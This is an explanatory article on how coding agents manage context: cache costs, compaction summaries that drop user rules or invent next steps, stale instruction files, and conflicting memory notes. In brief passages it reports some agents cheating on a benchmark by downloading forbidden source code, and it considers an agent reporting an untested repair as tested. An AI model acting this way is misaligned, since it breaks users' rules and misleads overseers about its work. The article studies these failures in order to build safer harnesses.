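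Removing text also changes what the agent does next. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of two coding agents' histories in 42 ways. When they deleted tool outputs after a delay of two turns, the share of reads that fetched text the agent had already seen rose to as much as 7.5 times its usual level. With discounted caching, none of the 42 comparisons with delayed deletion was cheaper, and 26 were significantly more expensive. Nothing but the agents had changed the files, so these reads mostly recovered text the agents had already seen. Rereading would be useful if the deleted text were outdated, because the agent would get the new version.

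Rewriting adds no extra cost once the cache has expired, since the provider has to reprocess the whole history anyway. In Claude Code, the main conversation's cache expires after five minutes without a request for users who pay through the API, and after an hour for subscribers within their usage limits. If a user with an API key spends ten minutes editing files by hand before returning to the session, the harness could refresh every outdated observation at almost no extra cost. It could also do this during compaction, which replaces the conversation history. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude Code as updating old reads at either point.

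### Cheaper ways to correct old text

Appending a short correction keeps the cache but leaves both versions in the context. Bojie Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested this with decisions such as whether to cancel an order, which the rule allows only while the order is pending. After the status changed from pending to shipped, a one-line correction at the end of the context led small open models to the right decision about as reliably as processing the whole corrected context. Plainly stating the new value was enough. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and think again lowered the probability of the right decision to 0.81. In a test of a running server, the correction kept 98.5% of the prompt in the cache.

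Bojie Li also tried updating only the cached values for the changed word, which would let an in-place edit require almost no computation. Without written reasoning, the models kept acting on the old status because they had already worked out the decision while processing the rule and the status, and had stored it in the cached values of later tokens. The changed word's values accounted for less than 1% of the decision. When an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before it answered, updating only that word's values was enough.

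Other researchers are trying to make edits to earlier text need less compute by recomputing only part of what follows. *PatchKV* (2026) covers edits in the middle of a context, such as replacing an outdated tool result. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) lets the user choose what fraction of the later text to update. According to *Callo* (2026), harnesses add text only at the end because caching makes that efficient, not because agents work best that way. These methods require control over the server that runs the model, so someone who uses a model through an API can't add them.

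A correction at the end may also work less well when the old value looks just as current. *StaleBench* (2026) found that when memory systems returned both versions of a fact, the answers depended on their order and on whether the year was visible. Two systems that returned the same first result for every question still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the dates were hidden. A harness that appends a correction should therefore name the source, give the time of the change, and state that the new value replaces the old one. Nobody appears to have compared such corrections with Concord's in-place repairs in long coding sessions.

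*AECP* (2026), a system for several coding agents, tracks program elements such as functions instead of ranges of text. Each agent registers the elements its work uses. When another agent changes or removes one, the harness marks every agent registered for that element as outdated, and those agents can't finish their tasks until they have read the new version. This prevents an agent from ignoring the notice, but only for elements it has registered.

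These corrections don't rewrite any message, plan or draft that the agent has already based on the old value. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes an attempt to repair drafts by working out how a changed fact should alter them. Scores rose from 0.686 to 0.736 on one benchmark but did not improve on a harder set of cases.

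## Handling summaries and notes that stand in for the source

A harness can refresh an old observation because it can trace the text to its source file. It can rarely do this for a summary, so Concord leaves summaries as they are when a source changes. But after compaction, a summary may be all the agent has left of its earlier reading, and in a later session it may have only a note or an instruction file.

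### What happens at compaction

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes the process for agents whose harness calls a separate model, the compressor, to write the summary. In most products the compressor is the same model as the agent.

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context as the session goes on. When the count passes a set limit, it pauses the agent.
2. It sends the compressor the fixed prompt *P*, the previous summary *Mₜ₋₁*, the history since that summary *Hₜ*, and the latest exchange *Rₜ*, along with instructions on what to include.
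3. The compressor writes a new summary, *Mₜ* = *C*(*P*, *Mₜ₋₁*, *Hₜ*, *Rₜ*).
4. The harness removes the old summary and the history from the context. The agent continues from *P*, *Mₜ* and *Rₜ*.

From the second compaction onwards, the compressor works partly from its own earlier summary. A detail missing from that summary can come back only if the agent rereads the source or the user repeats it.

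Harnesses differ in what they keep as the fixed prompt. In Min and Chen's experiments, the user's task stays in the context word for word. In Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues' experiments (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026), the summary also replaces the user's first message, so the agent keeps only the parts of the task that the summary repeats.

An old observation is exact text from a named source, so a program can compare it with the current file. Suppose the online shop's agent has read a free-shipping threshold of 100 in the settings file and has guessed, without opening the help page, that the page is out of date. The compressor writes, "Free shipping from 100. Help page is outdated and needs rewriting." Both statements look like facts, although only the first came from a file. Neither includes a file name, a line number or a time, so a harness can't check them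 against their sources.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the compressor has to predict what the agent will need, and that once the summary has replaced the history, everything the agent does depends on that prediction. An agent with a wrong summary acts consistently with it, so its behaviour gives no warning. In one case, a user wanted calls to a function removed from one file and kept in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. In another, an agent had three candidate answers to a research question, but the summary listed only two. The agent never returned to the third, which was correct.

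Their remedy is to let the agent keep working from the full history while the compressor writes the summary. Another model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in the meantime. With two small open models, this raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. On web-research tasks, 97% of compaction errors first showed in the agent's first step after compaction. On coding tasks, 60% showed in that step and 88% within three steps. A reviewer with little time to read a session log can therefore start with the few steps after each compaction.

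### Rules that exist only in the context

Salle and colleagues tested whether agents still have their instructions after compaction. They ran coding agents in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose source code it can't see. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every compaction summary for each rule. A person independently labelled 110 summaries and mostly agreed with the model. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the summaries may have lost slightly more rules than it found.

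On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. The compressor's instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models followed this request to very different degrees:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

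The overall averages don't show this difference. About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions, but fewer than 3% would have survived if every summary had lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did. Some models seem to drop the rules almost at once, while others keep copying them. The later averages also come mainly from the GPT models, which compacted more often. At the lowest limit, the two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

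An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that is missing from its summary. Some agents in these runs did cheat, for example by downloading the original source code, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

Compaction had much less effect on how well the agents did their tasks. When Salle and colleagues varied the limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

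Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to where the information is stored. An agent can recover its progress by reopening the code it has written, but the rules existed only in a message that the harness had removed. The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, which contained 269 instructions that still applied when the context was compacted. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work (such as pausing for review between phases) and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone (such as a module the agent shouldn't touch).

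Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and added the file's location to the summary. No model's task score improved beyond the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench. An agent has little reason to search a long transcript for a rule if nothing in the summary shows that the rule is missing. Having a cheaper model write the summaries was also risky. With summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 did as well as before, but GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.59 to 0.43.

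### How much the files can restore

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the explanation about files. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped one successful run of each after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, and had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary. They tested twelve models as the compressor and kept the agent the same, so differences in the results come mainly from the summaries.

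The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. With Claude Opus 5 as the compressor it finished 68.5%, the best result, and with the weakest compressor 46.0%. The averages for web research and coding went in opposite directions as the run progressed. For coding, the researchers also tried giving the agent the half-finished files without any summary, and starting again from the original files:

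| Run stopped after | Web research, with summary | Coding, with files and summary | Coding, with files only | Coding, from the original files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Late in coding tasks, the agent could finish 71.9% of them from the files alone, and adding the summary raised that by 14 percentage points. Early on, the summary didn't help. A web-research agent has no such files, so what it has learned is in its context, and it has more to lose by the end of a run. An agent that writes reports from web pages is therefore at more risk from compaction than one that edits code, unless it saves its findings with their sources as it goes.

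The test is harsher than most real sessions. The coding histories were only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens long, so a summary a tenth of that length could hold only a few hundred tokens. The agent was also limited to the number of further actions the original run had needed. If that run had 10 steps left, an agent that used two to reopen files had eight for the rest of the work. Some of the failures therefore came from having to reread files under a tight step limit, and an agent with a few more steps might have recovered.

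Chen, Chen and colleagues also compared the failed runs with the summaries behind them. Agents repeated work 18.2 percentage points more often when a summary had left out something critical. They committed to an answer without checking it 10.5 points more often when the summary had distorted the goal or a constraint. These are correlations within failed runs, but they suggest two signs to look for in a log: repeated searches after a compaction, which point to missing information, and a sudden confident answer, which may point to a distorted summary.

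### Guesses that become pending work

Compressors also add content. Min and Chen collected 29 compressor instructions from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. A compressor given one of those 21 has to reason about the task as well as record it.

To see what it writes, they ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The summaries followed the format of the open-source harness OpenClaw. A decision model called Jev then judged whether each entry contained information from a tool's output or from the previous summary:

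| Part of the summary | Entries | Without such a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The 67.7% overstates how much of the pending work the compressor made up. The user's task didn't count as a source, because the agent could still see it, so a to-do that correctly restated the task counted as unsupported. Jev also tended to reject entries that did have a source, so all these percentages are upper limits. In a separate check, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. An entry without a source needs checking, but the missing source is only weak evidence that the entry is wrong.

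Wrong summaries can still do a lot of damage. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The compressor recorded the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In another, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, which had a yes or no for each habit, except that he hadn't meditated today. The compressor recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line instead of changing it to "no".

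Of Min and Chen's 270 runs, 44 failed. They set aside nine because the task itself was faulty and traced the causes of the other 35. In 29 of those, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the agent's summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, 3 contradicted a tool output, and 4 were supported. Agents presumably follow their summaries in successful runs too, so this count alone doesn't show that the entries caused the failures. The evidence is also limited because language models did the tracing and the 35 runs come from only ten scenarios.

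An experiment provides better evidence. Min and Chen removed every entry that Jev considered unsupported, at every compaction, and changed nothing else. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs, on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work:

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary summaries | Unsupported entries removed | No compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
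| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The smallest gain was two tasks out of 95 and could be chance, but all four results were improvements. The agents did better with less text, although most of the deleted entries were probably correct. They didn't need those entries because the user's own wording was still in the context. Min and Chen didn't test a harness that removes the user's messages, where the same deletion could remove the last copy of an instruction.

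Removing unsupported decisions and to-dos from a summary once isn't enough, because the compressor wrote new ones each time. Each new summary had about four, though only about a fifth of the earlier ones reappeared in the next summary.

### Loss, invention and admitting ignorance

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) found that a model can also report that its summary lacks a fact instead of guessing. They gave Claude 2,000 invented facts about drugs, each with an exact measurement, and had it compress the 111,000 characters to about 3,000. They then asked about 20 of the facts. Claude answered 8 correctly and replied that it didn't have the information for the other 12.

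With only 20 questions, the true rate of wrong answers could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The 60% loss also looks too low, because at the original length per fact, 3,000 characters have room for only about 54 of the 2,000 facts, or 3%. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test with milder compression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of the questions correctly after the text had shrunk to half its length, and none after it had shrunk to a fifth. The model admitted the gaps, which is the more useful result.

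In the same paper, Zahn and Chana also placed 20 unusual project decisions in a long conversation, such as a retry limit of 7 where 3 is usual. Of these decisions, 91% survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. This time the model didn't report that anything was missing, and it went back to the usual defaults.

The type of question explains most of the difference. When asked for one drug's measurement, the model can tell that the summary lacks it, and it can't guess the number. An agent that is writing code needs a retry limit and has no reason to suspect that the user ever chose one, so it writes 3. The list test by Tirmazi and colleagues, described earlier, falls in between, because yes and no are both plausible answers to whether an item was on the list. Inventions come instead from the compressor's instructions, which call for next steps, so it writes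 some whether or not the history settles what they should be.

An agent may handle gaps in the same summary differently depending on the task. Suppose a shop's summary doesn't mention that refunds take 10 working days. The agent may admit that it doesn't know if someone asks directly how long refunds take, but write 5 working days, a common figure, if asked for a help page. If the summary also includes "Next: email customers about the new refund policy", the agent may announce a policy change that nobody made. Testing an agent only with direct questions will show its most honest behaviour and can miss these other errors.

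The studies also differ on whether omitted or invented information does more harm. Chen, Pan and colleagues attribute about 90% of compaction failures to omissions. In most of the failures in Min and Chen's runs, the agent acted on something the compressor had written. But Min and Chen kept the user's task in the context, which prevents one important kind of omission, and they looked for failures in which the agent carried out an entry, which is a poor way to find omissions. Chen, Pan and colleagues used smaller models on web research and coding. Neither ratio is likely to hold for other agents.

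### Instruction files from earlier sessions

A summary usually lasts for one session, but an agent loads an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md in every session on a project. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* cites an earlier survey that found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects.

The study examined three real cases in which a project had moved some code and its instruction file still gave the old location. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs in these projects, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or deleted. Everything else stayed the same over 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old location:

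| What the line describes | Line outdated | Line corrected | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command that runs the tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used the outdated line when their work required what it described. Every bug fix ends with a test run, so nearly every agent ran the outdated test command. No agent needed the outdated code location, because the bug reports and failing tests led elsewhere. But in the project with the outdated procedure, Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs, even though the bug report named the right module. None of the runs that used an old location opened the instruction file to check it.

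The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run whichever version of the line they had, so a test of the final code would have shown nothing wrong. But Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the correct one. That was the only clear difference in effort, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

More worryingly, the outdated command could look as if it had worked. The old test folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and reported an error. But the agents had sent its output through `tail`, a program that shows the last lines of a text, and the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair ran no tests. The agents usually noticed this from the output and recovered within a few calls, but a less careful agent could have reported the repair as tested.

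No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and none was asked to. In 21 of the 133 runs that used an old location, the agent mentioned the problem in its final reply but never suggested fixing the line. The next session therefore starts with the same error. Deleting the line worked less well than correcting it. Without the test command, Sonnet needed as many calls as with the outdated one because it had to work out how to run the tests. In a quarter of the runs on the procedure, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

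### Notes and memories that disagree

Some agents save facts between sessions in a memory system, a program that stores short statements and looks up the relevant ones later. If a user moves house, the system may hold both the old and new addresses. In the case from *STALE* described earlier, the old address ranked so far above the new one that an agent given only the first few results might never receive the new address.

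A model that sees both versions may still not recognise that they conflict. *MemConflict* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems by inserting contradictory memories, and scored separately whether each system found the right memory and whether it recognised the conflict. According to *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a report by a small Japanese calligraphy business, none of the six scored above 0.25 for recognising conflicts. The benchmark simulates a personal assistant, so the scores may not carry over to project notes, but they suggest that adding a correction to a memory without removing the old entry is unreliable.

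The calligraphy business runs about a dozen agents for work such as website engineering and customer relations. Each agent loaded a notes file at the start of every session and added to it at the end. Nine of these files had grown to between 9 and 122 kilobytes, and one contained an old status banner. During the session in which the business emptied that file, the agent gave three confident, wrong answers that repeated the banner. Each time, only checking the original record corrected the error. The agent had probably loaded the banner before the file was emptied. If so, deleting a note protects only sessions that start afterward.

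In this observational report, one business measured the size of the files in its own system but not how much harm they did, and it ran no comparison with agents that had shorter notes. Its theory is that a model imitates what it reads, so a long diary leads to more long entries. That is plausible but untested.

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* reports that after a business emptied one agent's notes, it found that another file the agent loaded at startup had become a 66-kilobyte journal covering 144 past sessions. The business concluded that every file an agent loads automatically needs a rule for removing old entries. The paper warns against deleting everything, because the files contained some lasting lessons that nobody had recorded elsewhere. It recommends moving those lessons to a permanent set of rules first, then replacing the rest with pointers to the original records.

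### Writing summaries and notes that an agent can check

These results support treating the user's requests, the sources' contents, and the model's conclusions differently.

The user's instructions should be kept word for word, especially those about how to work and what to leave alone. It is safest for the harness to copy them into the context after each compaction, so that they don't depend on the compressor. If the harness can't do this, the user can put them in the project's instruction file. At the earlier price of $1 per million cached tokens, sending 100 tokens of rules with 500 requests costs 5 cents. Someone has to remove rules that the user has withdrawn, or the copied instructions will be out of date.

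When the agent can read a source again, a pointer to it is more useful in the summary than its contents. The pointer should give the file, the relevant part, and the time or version of the last read. Results that take a lot of work to reproduce, such as a long test run, should stay in the summary with the command and the version of the code. Findings from web research should stay too, each with its address and the exact passage, because the agent can't recover them from project files.

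A summary can include the model's own conclusions if they are labeled as such. It should separate candidates the agent has ruled out from those it hasn't checked yet, and mark next steps as proposals. Hermes, an open-source agent, places a notice above every summary telling the agent to treat the summary as background, not as instructions. Nobody appears to have tested how much that notice helps.

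For the online shop, the difference could look like this:

| In the history | Risky entry | Safer entry |
|---|---|---|
| User: "Update the help page, but don't touch the checkout code." | Update the shop's shipping information | The user's sentence, word for word |
| The agent read a threshold of 100 in the settings | Free shipping from 100 | Threshold: see the settings file, shipping section, last read at 10:40 |
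| All 42 tests passed | Tests pass | 42 of 42 tests passed at 11:05, with the command and code version |
| The agent suspects that the returns page is outdated | Fix the outdated returns page | Unchecked: returns page may be outdated, compare with the returns policy |

Even a good summary can't replace the source for every purpose. The harness, or a standing instruction if the harness has no such feature, should make the agent read the source again in these situations:

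- It is about to edit a file that it last read before the compaction.
- It is about to write an exact value, a quotation, or a claim about "all" or "none" of something, and has it only from a summary or note.
- The source's current version differs from the one recorded in the pointer.
- It is about to do something hard to undo because a summary lists it as the next step. Here it should reread the user's request as well.

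A read also costs less just after compaction than just before it. The read in the earlier example cost about 36 cents with 100,000 tokens in the context, and would cost about 26 cents if compaction had reduced the context to 5,000. If an error costs $20 to repair, rereading is then worthwhile when the agent's version has more than a 1.3% chance of being wrong. In Min and Chen's check, both supported and unsupported entries were wrong 8 to 9% of the time, so rereading is well worth the cost for entries that matter to the task.

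The best time to check a summary is before the harness discards the history, while both texts are still available. A script can confirm that every rule from the user appears in the summary word for word. A model, preferably not the compressor, can then look for a source for each remaining entry. When Min and Chen had the compressor judge its own entries, the agents were less reliable than with ordinary summaries in three of four settings. The harness should move entries without a source under the heading for unchecked conclusions, or it can delete them if the user's instructions are saved elsewhere.

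Instruction files need a similar check whenever somebody moves or renames code. A script can extract every path from the file and test whether it still exists. It can also run the documented test command and confirm that at least one test runs, which would have caught the empty test runs. If a path has moved, the file's maintainer should correct the line rather than just delete it. Agents are unlikely to report an outdated line unless asked, so it is worth adding a request to the file that they mention any such lines in their final reply.
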